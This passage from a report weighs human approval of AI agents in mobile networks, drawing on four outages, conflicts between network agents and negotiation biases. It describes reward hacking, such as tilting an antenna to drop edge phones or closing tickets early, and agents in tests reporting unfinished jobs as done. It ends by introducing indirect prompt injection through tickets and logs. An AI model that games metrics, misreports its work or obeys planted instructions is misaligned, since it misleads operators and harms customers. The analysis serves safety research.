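Suppose the 10,000 weekly changes come in ten groups of 1,000, and each group has a 0.1% chance of being entirely wrong. The average is still ten wrong changes and 150 lost cell-minutes a week. But in about 99 weeks out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and in the other week 1,000 cells fail together. This agent has a 59% chance of getting through its first year without an error. An operator couldn't distinguish it from an agent with scattered mistakes by average error rate alone, and would probably prefer it after comparing their first-year records.

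Scattered errors also do less harm per cell. CCS Insight points out that people who lose one cell can easily find another nearby that works. That is no longer easy when the neighbouring cells fail too. A large failure can also take far longer than 15 minutes to repair, partly because all the phones try to reconnect at once.

Agents probably make correlated errors more often than engineers do, although engineers also share procedures and databases. Engineers differ somewhat in their habits and knowledge, while an operator may run the same model with the same instructions across its whole network. An approver can catch a shared error only by using information or judgement that the agent didn't use.

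### A review that nobody did

The example assumes that approval catches a fixed share of bad changes. Four large outages show how approval works in practice. People made the changes in all four, so the outages are evidence about approval, not about AI agents.

AT&T's outage is the clearest case for approval. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), investigated it and described what happened in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). An employee had misconfigured a new piece of network equipment. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did. At 2:42 a.m., during routine night maintenance, another employee put the equipment into the live network.

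Downstream equipment passed the error on. An automatic "protect mode" then cut the core network off from the masts to stop the fault from spreading. By 2:45 a.m. AT&T had lost all voice and 5G data service nationwide. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to the emergency number 911.

AT&T's staff took nearly two hours to reverse the change. All the phones then tried to register again at once, which overwhelmed the systems that admit them to the network. Full service took at least 12 hours to return. No human could have stepped in during the three minutes between the change and the collapse, so an approval step could only have helped before the change was made at 2:42.

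The FCC concluded that adequate peer review should have stopped the change. In a November notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC added that missing peer reviews and management approvals had contributed to other recent outages.

The FCC also found that the outage wouldn't have happened if downstream equipment had had the right controls. AT&T scanned its network for equipment without those controls and added them within 48 hours. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't go ahead until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete. Before that, maintenance could go ahead even when two employees didn't follow the review rule. An agent that needs approval can be held to a stricter check, in which the software that applies changes rejects any without a recorded approval.

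### A good record that lowered the bar

At Rogers, the Canadian operator, software reduced the review required for part of a network upgrade. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent study, describes a seven-phase upgrade of the core network that Rogers at first rated "High" risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, a risk assessment algorithm cut the rating to "Low" for the sixth. As a result, staff didn't have to seek higher levels of approval or test the change in a laboratory.

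In that phase, on 8 July 2022, staff cleaning up router configurations deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. Xona Partners says an overload limit, which the routers lacked, could have prevented the failure. The outage lasted about 26 hours, and more than 12 million customers lost service, including the 911 emergency line and some electronic payments.

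The algorithm used past success as evidence of safety, and operators plan to extend agents' authority on the same basis. Five successes are very little evidence, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% by the calculation applied to RAN Guardian's five Carnival sites. That calculation also assumes the phases were alike, and success in an earlier phase is hardly evidence of what deleting a filter would do in the sixth.

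Rogers's process for auditing changes failed to flag this one, and a more senior approver might have missed the problem too. A laboratory test on a realistic copy of the network would have had a good chance of exposing the flood. The higher rating would have required both the senior approval and the test.

The recovery was slow because Rogers's engineers relied on the failed network to reach the equipment and to talk to one another. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so staff had trouble deciding which one to reverse. An agent that makes 10,000 changes a week makes about one a minute. Unless its log links each change to its effects, engineers would have many more changes to check.

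### Three reviewers who missed the same step

The Australian operator Optus had the reviews that AT&T lacked, but they did not prevent an outage. On 18 September 2025, work on a firewall in South Australia blocked calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, for almost 14 hours. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, and the Australian telecoms society TelSoc published a detailed account of it.

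An Optus engineer wanted the firewall isolated during the upgrade "to err on the side of caution", although staff hadn't done so in six earlier upgrades of the same type. Isolating it is safe only if someone first diverts the traffic, and Optus didn't clearly ask its contractor, Nokia, to do that. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that lacked this step, instead of a newer one that its staff had used at the same site weeks before. Reviewers missed the omission in three peer reviews. Nokia had also rated the change as having "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review.

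When Nokia's staff locked the gateway shortly after midnight, ordinary calls soon connected through other routes, but 455 of 605 attempted emergency calls failed. ACS (2026), the Australian computing society, reports that the outage has since been linked to two deaths. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court.

Three independent reviews that each caught 80% of errors would let through fewer than one error in 100. But the Optus reviewers weren't independent in that sense, because they all read the same procedure. They probably checked it for mistakes in the steps it contained, and a missing step is much harder to notice than a wrong one.

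Schott blamed carelessness and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), by a blogger who writes about system failures, objects that the engineer who did the work correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had reviewed. The blogger is right about that. An agent that follows an approved plan exactly will cause the same outage if the plan is wrong. The objection applies less to the choice of the old procedure, which was a mistake whether or not anyone was careless. The review never established why Nokia chose it.

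Staff could have kept the outage short, because service returned within minutes once Nokia unlocked the gateway. Alerts began minutes after the work started, but Nokia's staff attributed the first one to the planned work. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure limited to a few states. It tested the emergency number only after an ambulance service reported the problem at 1:31 p.m. An agent reading the same national total would also have had little reason to reverse the change.

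Before the outage, Optus had shortened a timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that certain phones could retry failed emergency calls sooner. During the outage, the shorter timer probably made phones less likely to switch to another operator's network. An engineer approving a firewall upgrade would have had little reason to think of that timer.

### A fault that wasn't in the records

Staff at Telstra, another Australian operator, had put their change in the company's highest risk category, according to an external investigation, Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026). The change was still approved locally, and the technical review of the procedure was inadequate.

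On 8 July 2026, engineers replaced the chassis of a time server in Melbourne to fix its power supply. The server got its time from a GPS card. GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number that resets to zero every 1,024 weeks, so the receiver has to work out which cycle it is in. The card lacked a firmware update for handling this reset, so when it restarted, it gave a date 1,024 weeks in the past, in November 2006.

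The wrong date spread because Telstra's time servers could take the time from one another in a loop. The rest of the network accepted the date that most of the available sources gave, and soon most of them gave a date in 2006. Customers started losing service at around 4 a.m. Telstra had restored service to most contract customers by 12:12 p.m., but it didn't fix the last problems until 11 July.

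A vote among clocks protects a network only if the clocks fail independently, and these clocks had copied the same error. An operator could make a similar mistake by having a second agent approve the first agent's changes, if both use the same model or read the same faulty database.

A careful reviewer could have read every document about the July change and still missed the danger, because Telstra had no record of the server's configuration apart from the server itself. In October 2025 staff had started using the GPS card as a workaround for a connection that kept failing, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the design. An account of a later parliamentary hearing, republished by TelSoc, says that Telstra blamed both this undocumented change and the missed update. Requiring approval would probably have helped more in October, when the reviewer would have been assessing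 the workaround itself.

No one checked the date after the work either. The server came back online at 2:50 a.m., and the first flood of alarms reached staff at 4:20, so checking it would have revealed the fault up to an hour and a half sooner. Telstra accepted the findings in *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* and said it now tests more changes in laboratories.

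### Which of the four would approval have stopped?

| Outage | Review before the change | Would approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, February 2024 | Required, but nobody did it | Probably |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Reduced after an algorithm lowered the risk rating | Possibly, if it had included a laboratory test |
| Optus, September 2025 | Three peer reviews | No: all three missed the error |
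| Telstra, July 2026 | Local approval and a weak technical review | Only if the reviewer had inspected the server itself |

Approval had only one probable success in these four cases, but we can't infer its overall catch rate from them because inquiries look at changes that got through. Any bad changes that reviewers at these companies stopped would not appear in outage reports. An operator could estimate its own catch rate by planting known errors among the changes that engineers review.

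Each change was physically small, involving one piece of equipment, one filter, one gateway or one server. How far the damage spread depended on where in the network the change was made. This complicates the cell-counting in the invented example, because a command that changes no cells directly can still take down every cell in the country.

Technology Audit Partners uses the term "sovereign functions" for services that the whole network relies on, such as timekeeping, routing and the system that turns names into addresses. Backup equipment doesn't help much if it receives the same bad data from these services, and neither does dividing the network by region. An agent with access to the time servers could therefore cause a network-wide failure with a single mistake, while one that can adjust only handover offsets can't easily do so even if it's wrong fairly often. Deutsche Telekom's plan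 to keep human approval for critical changes, which Tomás reported in October 2026, makes sense if "critical" means changes to those shared functions and not simply changes that look large.

### Has an agent caused an outage yet?

One web search and one search of news since June 2026 found no outage at a mobile operator attributed to an AI agent. Two searches can't rule one out, and the public might not hear of one.

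Few operators let agents act alone, and those that do mostly confine them to routine work. Agents' mistakes may also be too small to report. In the US, the general reporting rule covers only outages that last at least 30 minutes, so the hypothetical 15-minute failure of 1,000 cells wouldn't count. The reports that operators do file are confidential by default. An operator also may not know that an agent was responsible. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did and why. Without that proof, staff might record an agent's mistake as an ordinary configuration error.

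A possible example of the risk comes from cloud computing. *AI Coding Agent Causes Major AWS Outage at Amazon* (Aurelius, 2026) relays reports that engineers at Amazon's cloud business gave its coding agent, Kiro, a minor software issue to fix. A 13-hour disruption followed, mainly affecting one customer-facing service in parts of mainland China. The evidence is weak because the account is second-hand, and it doesn't establish whether an approver would have caught the problem.

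AT&T's protect mode is much better documented. It wasn't an AI agent, but it automatically disconnected the network nationwide, as designed, before a fault could spread. Nobody approved the action at the time. AT&T had accepted the rule in advance but hadn't prepared for 125 million devices trying to reconnect. An operator that approves an agent's list of permitted actions makes the same kind of decision, and also has to work out what would happen if the agent took one of those actions everywhere at once.

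### People make mistakes and tire of checking

People caused all four outages, so if agents make fewer mistakes, requiring human approval could leave customers worse off. *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%* (Tomás, 2026) reports the Finnish operator's own figure, which counts incidents but doesn't measure their size. An operator could go from ten small failures to two failures and still be worse off if one of the two affects the whole country.

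A stronger version of the reply is that approvers are unlikely to stay alert. In the invented example, one change in 1,000 is wrong, so an engineer who spends five minutes on each change will come across an error about once every 83 hours, or roughly every two working weeks. An engineer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, makes this worse. Each good proposal gives the engineer another reason to trust the next one. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the operator still pays for 833 hours a week but stops two errors instead of eight, and the approval log looks the same.

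The outages offer only indirect evidence of this bias. The Rogers outage comes closest, because staff relied on a rating that software had produced, but they were following the company's process, so this wasn't a lapse of attention. At Optus and Telstra, reviewers missed serious problems in plans that people had written. Those failures show that review is unreliable, but not that people check a machine's work less carefully than a colleague's.

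The chatbot trial at ShowNet is more encouraging, since engineers there were clearly willing to mark down the chatbot's troubleshooting answers. But they saw bad answers all the time, which made it easy to stay suspicious. People who approve an agent's changes don't get that practice when only one change in 1,000 is wrong.

Approvers can also be too busy or too poorly informed to do more than glance at a proposed change. In the CTBench tests, even correct diagnoses often came without the full evidence, and an approver can't gather it in five minutes.

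Over time, engineers may lose the skills that make their approval worth having. Someone who no longer configures routers gets slower at spotting a bad configuration, and new staff may never learn to spot one. These same people have to take over when the agent fails, probably on a harder fault than those it handles every day.

Telstra's outage shows the effects of such a shortage, although the investigators didn't blame automation for it. Too few people understood the timing system. In October 2025, staff saw a reading that showed the Melbourne server was taking its time from the wrong source, but they didn't recognise what it meant. On the night of the outage, the two main timing engineers had gone off duty for a mandatory rest by the time anyone knew about the damage. The remaining support staff couldn't find out what work had been done or whom to call. An operator could end up in the same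 position if an agent handled its timing faults for several years and the specialists moved on.

This is a good argument for reviewing fewer changes, but it doesn't justify ending review altogether. Fatigue and automation bias come mainly from the volume of routine checks, which prevent the least damage. If the operator in the invented example let the agent act alone on most one-cell changes and reviewed only the 100 changes with the greatest possible reach, the same 833 hours would allow more than eight hours for each. That's enough time to inspect the equipment, run a laboratory test and look for what the plan has left out. Choosing the 100 is hard, though. Rogers's algorithm and Nokia's "no impact" rating were both meant to identify which changes needed a closer look, and both missed the dangerous change.

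## What happens when several agents steer the same cells?

A change that is harmless by itself can cause problems when combined with another agent's change. An engineer who approves changes one at a time will usually miss this, as will software that checks them individually. Operators are likely to have this problem often, because they may run separate agents for load balancing, dropped calls and energy saving on the same cells, much as T-Mobile already runs Dynamic CX alongside its energy-saving program.

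### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN specifications distinguish direct, indirect and implicit conflicts between xApps. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) notes that similar conflicts can arise between rApps, which operate more slowly. Language-model agents mostly work at that slower speed.

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. For example, a coverage application raises a cell's transmit power, and an energy-saving application lowers it again. If nothing coordinates them, the later command takes effect. The coverage application may then learn the wrong effect of raising power, because it attributes the next measurements to a power level that is no longer in force.

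In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same outcome. Antenna tilt and the cell individual offset both move the border at which phones change cells. If one application adjusts the tilt and another the offset, each may keep reacting to the other's changes, making the border swing back and forth.

In an implicit conflict, the applications have different goals and interfere in a way nobody foresaw. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of one application that changes a cell's bandwidth while another divides the cell among network slices. Suppose the slicing application reserves 30 of a cell's 51 resource blocks for emergency video. If the other application halves the bandwidth to save energy, only about 24 blocks remain, too few for the reservation, even though neither application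 changed the other's settings.

An engineer who knows how bandwidth affects slices would probably foresee this conflict. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, describe an implicit conflict as one that engineers can detect only while the network is running. Once engineers have found and recorded the effect, they can treat it as an indirect conflict. Whether a conflict counts as implicit or indirect therefore depends partly on how well the engineers understand their network. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) also calls the official definitions incomplete and says indirect and implicit conflicts are hard to tell apart.

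### A phone that bounces between two cells

The phone in the earlier handover example receives cell A at −95 dBm and cell B at −96 dBm. The hysteresis is 1 dB and the A3 offset is 2 dB, so without individual offsets a phone changes cells only when the other cell is more than 3 dB stronger. Cell A is busy, so a load agent sets an offset of +5 dB from A to B. B then scores −92 against A's −93, so the phone moves to B.

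Some of the phones that moved have a weaker signal than before, and a few calls drop. A handover agent that monitors dropped calls concludes that phones are staying on B for too long, so it sets an offset of +3 dB from B to A. The phone is now on B, with A as its neighbour:

$$-95 + 3 - 1 = -93 \;>\; -94 = -96 + 2$$

The phone returns to A, where the load agent's offset sends it to B again. This can continue even if the signal doesn't change. If the time to trigger is 320 milliseconds, the phone could change cells almost three times a second. Each handover uses signalling capacity and may briefly interrupt the phone's data.

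Neither offset would cause this alone. Let $d$ be the number of decibels by which A is stronger than B. The phone leaves A when $d < O_{AB} - 3$ and leaves B when $d > 3 - O_{BA}$, where $O_{AB}$ and $O_{BA}$ are the offsets in each direction. Some phones satisfy both conditions whenever

$$O_{AB} + O_{BA} > 2\,(Hys + Off) = 6\ \text{dB}$$

The agents' offsets of 5 and 3 dB are each below this limit, but they add up to 8 dB. Every phone for which A is between 0 and 2 dB stronger will bounce. An engineer who reviewed the two changes separately would probably approve both, and both would pass a range check. A check on the sum would catch the problem only if it covered both agents.

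The agents may not resolve the conflict by themselves either, even if each responds sensibly to its own measurements. Suppose the handover agent detects the bouncing and raises the hysteresis to 2 dB on both cells. The limit rises to 8 dB, and the overlap disappears. But phones now move from A to B only if A is less than 1 dB stronger, so A keeps more of its load. If the load agent then raises its offset to 6 dB, the sum is 9 dB, and phones for which A is between 1 and 2 dB stronger start to bounce again.

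### What it costs to resolve a conflict

Researchers have simulated a similar conflict between load balancing and handover tuning. In 2023 the O-RAN specifications named the kinds of conflict but gave no method for detecting or resolving them. Adamczyk and Kliks proposed a checkpoint in the RIC that compares each command with those still in force. If two commands conflict, the checkpoint can favour whichever application the operator has ranked first.

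In a simulation of 19 base stations with 380 moving users, one application balanced load by adjusting cell individual offsets, while the other adjusted hysteresis and time to trigger to prevent lost connections and needless handovers. Giving the handover application priority cut handovers by over 7%, but more calls were blocked because the load application could no longer relieve full cells. Giving the load application priority cut blocked calls by over 7%, but handovers and lost connections increased.

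*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) shows the same trade-off in more detail, using a smaller simulation that covers 200 seconds in a network of one large and seven small base stations.

| Outcome | No conflict rule | Load application first | Handover application first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost radio links | 204 | 217 | 204 |
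| All handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |
| Average user satisfaction | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

Ranking the handover application first looks better overall, but it cut ping-pong handovers by only 3%. These handovers, in which a phone soon returns to its old cell, still made up 60% of the total. Either most of them had another cause or the priority rule did little to stop them. The paper gives one result per setting, so small differences, such as the 13 extra lost links, may be due to chance.

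A compromise between two applications can sometimes work better than giving one priority. Wadud and colleagues simulated four base stations and 100 users, with 500 repetitions. An energy-saving application set the transmit power to 3 dBm, and a handover application then asked for 50 dBm. The researchers compared applying the latest command, returning to the default of 30 dBm, giving either application priority, and a compromise that came as close as possible to both applications' minimum targets. The compromise lost about 17% fewer links and made 2.2% fewer handovers than applying the latest command. It also delivered almost twice as much data per unit of energy as giving either application priority.

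The compromise looks better in this test than it otherwise would, because the two requested power levels differ by a factor of 50,000. The method also needs a model to predict how each power level will affect users, and inaccurate predictions lead to a poor compromise. Returning to the default caused the most lost links, which matters for operators that plan to use default settings as a safe fallback.

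Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested the checkpoint over the air rather than in simulation, using one indoor cell and three phones. Every 10 seconds, two applications calculated how to divide the cell's capacity between two slices. One favoured a priority slice, and the other always split the capacity equally. With one phone in each slice, both gave each slice 50%. When another phone joined the priority slice, the first application's formula gave that slice 58%, which conflicted with the second application's 50%.

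In ten runs without a conflict rule, the applications kept overwriting each other's settings. In the least stable run, one phone's speed swung between about 10 and 24 Mbps, far more than a disagreement of 8 percentage points would seem to explain. In ten other runs, the checkpoint rejected the equal-split application's commands whenever the two applications conflicted. The standard deviation of the phones' speeds fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbps. Average speed rose slightly, from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbps, but it varied a lot from run to run.

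However, the equal-split application lost every dispute. The operator could have had the same stability by switching it off, an option the trial did not test. Priority rules are much harder to set when the operator needs both applications, as with load balancing and handover tuning.

### When the agents negotiate

A priority rule requires someone to rank the applications in advance. Language-model agents could instead negotiate, sending each other proposals and reasons until they agree. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, argue that such agents inherit biases that psychologists first described in people. Several of these could distort a negotiation over radio capacity:

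- Anchoring: the opening proposal limits where the agreement ends up, even if a very different split would work better.
- Framing: an agent makes a different decision when a report describes a cell as "80% used" instead of "20% free".
- Confirmation bias: an agent that suspects congestion queries only the counters that would show congestion.
- Authority bias: an agent accepts a supplier's performance report without checking the cell's own counters.
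- Herding: an agent abandons its own evidence because the other agents agree with each other.

For most of these biases, the tutorial gives formulas and hypothetical examples but no measurements. It does test anchoring, in 200 simulated negotiations over 60 MHz of bandwidth. One agent represents a broadband slice with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, and the other a slice with a limit of 10 milliseconds. When both agents opened with a bid that safely met their own limit, energy savings stayed at about 12%. With randomised opening bids, the median saving was about 17.5% and the best was 25%, but the broadband slice's delay rose from about 10 milliseconds to as much as 25.

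This is weak evidence that the language model has an anchoring bias, because ordinary code calculates the opening bid and instructs the model to repeat it exactly. The random bids are also usually lower than the fixed ones, and asking for less bandwidth saves energy whether or not the agents are biased.

The tutorial's other experiment is more convincing. A radio agent and a computing agent, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, drew on a shared memory of earlier deals as they negotiated. With an ordinary memory, they retrieved almost five past successes for every failure. Chergui and colleagues then changed the memory to give failures extra weight and reach further back. The agents now retrieved successes and failures about equally often, and the median energy saving rose from 27% to 38%. Removing only the extra weight on failures led to 35% more repeated breaches of the delay limit and unresolved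 negotiations. An agent that remembers mainly its successes seems to repeat its mistakes, at least in this simulator.

A log from that experiment shows a simpler weakness. The computing agent wrote in a proposal that a test had predicted a delay of 10.27 milliseconds, which is over the 10-millisecond limit, but ended the same message with a predicted delay of 3.91 milliseconds. The radio agent used the lower figure in its reply and never mentioned the contradiction. The final agreement met the limit, but neither agent had made the basic check of whether the two figures matched.

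Negotiation also takes time. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) uses several rounds because a single round would favour the agent that moves first. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (2026) allows up to five. Chergui and colleagues measured an average of 0.95 seconds per response with the same small model, so five rounds between two agents would take nearly 10 seconds. Reducing bias adds more time. For example, retrieving evidence both for and against a hypothesis roughly doubles the material the model must read.

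### Shared models and separate suppliers

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if they all run on the same model. Suppose an agent's measurements favour one split of a cell's capacity by odds of two to one. Two other agents favour a different split, each with equally strong evidence. If all the evidence is independent, the combined odds are two to one for the other split, and the agent should change its mind. But if the other two agents misread the same counter in the same way, their evidence should count only once, and the odds are even. An agent that counts it twice becomes too confident in the other split, and more copies of the same model would make this worse.

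Agents from different suppliers are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they know less about each other. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that O-RAN gives separately installed applications no channel for learning each other's goals. Agents could share their goals by negotiating, but this would work only if every supplier's agent described its goals accurately and in terms the others interpreted the same way.

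To show what can happen without such a channel, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran two agents on working base station software with a simulated radio link. A latency agent enlarged one slice's quota when delay was too high. An energy agent lowered the cell's total capacity limit when it found unused capacity. It therefore treated the latency agent's safety margin as waste and removed it. Both agents followed simple rules and didn't use a language model, so the conflict came from their goals and the delay in their measurements.

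The capacity limit never moved when the latency agent ran alone, but with both agents it swung by an average of 8.4 of the cell's 51 resource blocks, even after an initial settling period. The researchers then added an arbiter, which reduced the swing to 0.4 blocks. It rejected changes that would leave the quotas above the limit or that came too soon after an agent had changed the same setting.

| Share of measurements that missed the target | No agents | Latency agent alone | Both agents | Both agents with arbiter |
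|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in the protected slice | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Speed in the other slice | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

The arbiter protected the other slice very well, but the worst harm there occurred when the latency agent ran alone, so conflict between the agents can't have been the main cause. Delay in the protected slice was worst with the arbiter, although in every case the simulated radio link was slow enough to exceed the delay limit most of the time. Fixed settings with no agents did about as well as the arbiter on speed and better on delay. The agents and the arbiter did lower the capacity limit from 48 to about 44 blocks, which stood in for an energy saving. These results give an operator little reason to run either agent.

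### Why conflicts are hard to detect before acting

Software can catch a direct conflict before it takes effect because both commands change the same parameter. To catch an indirect conflict, it also needs a list of the parameters that affect the same outcome. No list covers implicit conflicts, so the checkpoint that Adamczyk and Kliks designed waits until a KPI gets worse, when customers may already have noticed, and then looks for recent changes that might explain the decline.

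The checkpoint looks for commands that affect the same cell, user or connection. In the bouncing example, the load agent's offset is one of cell A's settings and the handover agent's offset is one of cell B's. A check that treated the cells separately would miss the conflict, even though radio engineers know that both offsets move the same border. If different RICs control the two cells, they also have to exchange records of their recent changes.

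Predicting the size of an effect is difficult even with one parameter and one outcome. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates 13 base stations where a coverage application and an energy-saving application make opposing requests for transmit power. The system predicts the weakest phone's signal half a second ahead and adds an error margin based on past mistakes. In the paper's worked example, one application requests 1 dB more power and the other 1 dB less, but the margin is 3.36 dB. If the minimum acceptable signal is −95 dBm, only predictions above −91.64 or below −98.36 dBm fall outside the margin. For predictions between those levels, the system holds back the power cut and waits for another measurement.

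This caution reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%, but the system starts only after other software has detected a conflict. An indirect effect may also pass through several steps, for example from antenna tilt to cell border to load to users' speeds, and each step adds error.

Operators can test applications together before installing them. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, which profiles applications in a test environment and blocks combinations whose predicted conflict is too severe. But 17 applications can form 136 pairs and more than 131,000 combinations of any size, and a combination that works in light traffic may fail in heavy traffic. Profiles of language-model agents are even less dependable, because an agent may choose actions that it never took in testing, and its behaviour can change when the supplier updates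 the model.

In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted PACIFISTA to screen new requests that operators added to a busy network in ten simulated cases. With a strict threshold, the network met its targets in six cases, but only because PACIFISTA rejected every new request. With a looser threshold, PACIFISTA accepted one request, and the network met its targets in one case.

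Their own system doesn't catch every conflict before deployment. One language-model agent picks a combination of applications and screens it for direct and indirect conflicts. It treats implicit conflicts only as a risk, because the applications' descriptions don't reveal them. The system then deploys the combination and measures the results for two minutes. If the network misses a target, another agent diagnoses the failure, and the system tries again. With the model GPT-OSS 120B, the network met its targets in an average of 9 of the 10 cases, and the system accepted an average of 15.4 new requests in total. With Qwen 72B, the averages were 7.8 cases and 12.8 requests.

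The system needed an average of 2.2 attempts per case with GPT-OSS and 3.9 with Qwen. In a small over-the-air test, it encountered a conflict that it classed as implicit and made three attempts before rejecting the new request. On a public network, each failed attempt could give some customers about two minutes of worse service, because the agents would discover the conflict by causing it.

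## How can a wrong goal or false data lead an agent to a harmful change?

An agent that works as designed, and is the only one controlling its cells, can still harm the network if its goal leaves out something important or its data is false. In either case, the agent's own measurements may show an improvement.

### Better averages, worse service

Suppose ten phones share a cell's transmission time equally. Eight are near the mast and would each get 200 Mbps if they had the cell to themselves. Two are at the edge and would each get 20 Mbps. Each phone has a tenth of the time, so the near phones get 20 Mbps and the edge phones get 2 Mbps, for an average of 16.4 Mbps.

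The operator asks an agent to raise the average speed. The agent tilts the antenna further down, and the two edge phones lose their signal. The other eight phones now each get an eighth of the time and a speed of 25 Mbps, so the average rises by 52%.

In this hypothetical case, tracking the slowest phone as well as the average would not reveal the problem. A phone without a connection sends no measurements, so the slowest recorded speed also improves, from 2 to 25 Mbps. The dropped-call rate rises briefly when the two phones lose their connection to the cell, then returns to normal. The number of phones served falls from ten to eight, but that number varies a lot on an ordinary day.

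Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent exploits a gap in how the operator measures success instead of doing the intended job. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays a formal definition, in which a measure is hackable if an agent can score higher on it while the true result gets worse. If $\tilde J$ is the measured score, $J$ is what the operator really wants, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are two ways of running the cell, then

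$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

By this definition, most practical measures are hackable to some degree.

### Two cases from radio research

Some documented cases involve controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which try actions and learn from a numerical reward. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025), a controller chose how densely to pack data into each transmission. The standard method aimed for 10% block errors, but this controller had no error target, only a weight in its reward that set how much robustness counted. When that weight was set wrong, the controller learned to pack in more data than the channel could carry in one attempt and to rely on retransmissions. This led to high errors and eventually reduced throughput.

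*Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (2025) describes an agent that requests resource blocks for a network slice with a delay target. Its reward includes a penalty for each block. Under some conditions, only this penalty still affected the agent's choices, so the agent would have kept lowering its request until the slice had no blocks. The researchers changed the reward so that an agent that misses the target earns a higher reward by requesting more blocks.

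Engineers can spot both failures fairly easily, since a high error rate or a request for zero blocks shows up in the data, but the lost phones at the cell edge are harder to detect.

These cases may not carry over to agents built on language models, which usually read the operator's goal as text. Such an agent might infer an obvious limit that the operator forgot to mention, or it might take the goal literally. In the closest example, the system that Demirel and colleagues built raised a cell's throughput partly by lowering the speed promised to users with a poor signal, but the operator had allowed it to do so.

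### Faster repairs on paper

Ticket statistics have the same weakness. Suppose an operator has 100 faults a month and each takes five hours to repair. The operator then introduces an agent and judges it by repair time. The agent closes every ticket after two hours, but by then it has fixed only 70 of the faults. The other 30 customers complain again a day later, and staff fix each of those faults in five hours under a new ticket.

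The records now show 130 tickets averaging 2.7 hours, so repair time seems to have fallen by almost half. The 100 faults actually lasted 10.7 hours on average, more than twice as long as before.

This example is also invented, but agents can close tickets too early even without an incentive. Nobody rewarded the agents in the NetConfArena tests for speed, yet some reported unfinished jobs as finished.

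Bilal and colleagues want anyone who reports a repair time to say whether it ends with an approved plan, a completed change or a restored service. They also want each measure published with the known ways of gaming it. Rollback counts also need care, because they rise both when an agent proposes worse changes and when it gets better at catching bad ones. If an operator rewards an agent for a low count, the agent may leave bad changes in place.

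### The limit that nobody wrote down

Designers often give a radio controller several goals by combining KPIs into a single score, with a weight for each. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) finds that the choice of weights can substantially change what the controller learns, including how fairly it treats users. In a weighted score, a large enough gain on one KPI can offset any harm to another. If breaking a delay limit subtracts 10 points and the extra throughput adds 12, the controller breaks the limit. Some researchers therefore treat critical limits as separate constraints instead of giving them larger penalties.

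A constraint protects only what someone thought to include in it. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an energy-saving rApp switches off a cell because it has no traffic. That cell is the only one providing the emergency slice in its area. The traffic reading was accurate and the energy saving is real, but a traffic counter doesn't show that the cell is needed for future calls.

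Sharma works at Ericsson and uses the example to argue for a validation system he designed. The example is still plausible, because operators do want to switch off idle cells, and emergency coverage is easy to leave out of an energy goal.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An agent with a perfectly written goal can still make a harmful change if it acts on false information. That information may be planted, or it may just be old. At Optus, staff followed a 2022 procedure that lacked a vital step, and an agent that retrieved the same document could make the same mistake.

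Language models are especially exposed to planted text because they receive both instructions and evidence as text. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places an instruction in material that the agent will read for its work, and the agent follows it. An outsider may not need access to the operator's systems to do this. Customers write trouble tickets, and *LogJack* (2026) notes that cloud software often copies user input into its error logs.

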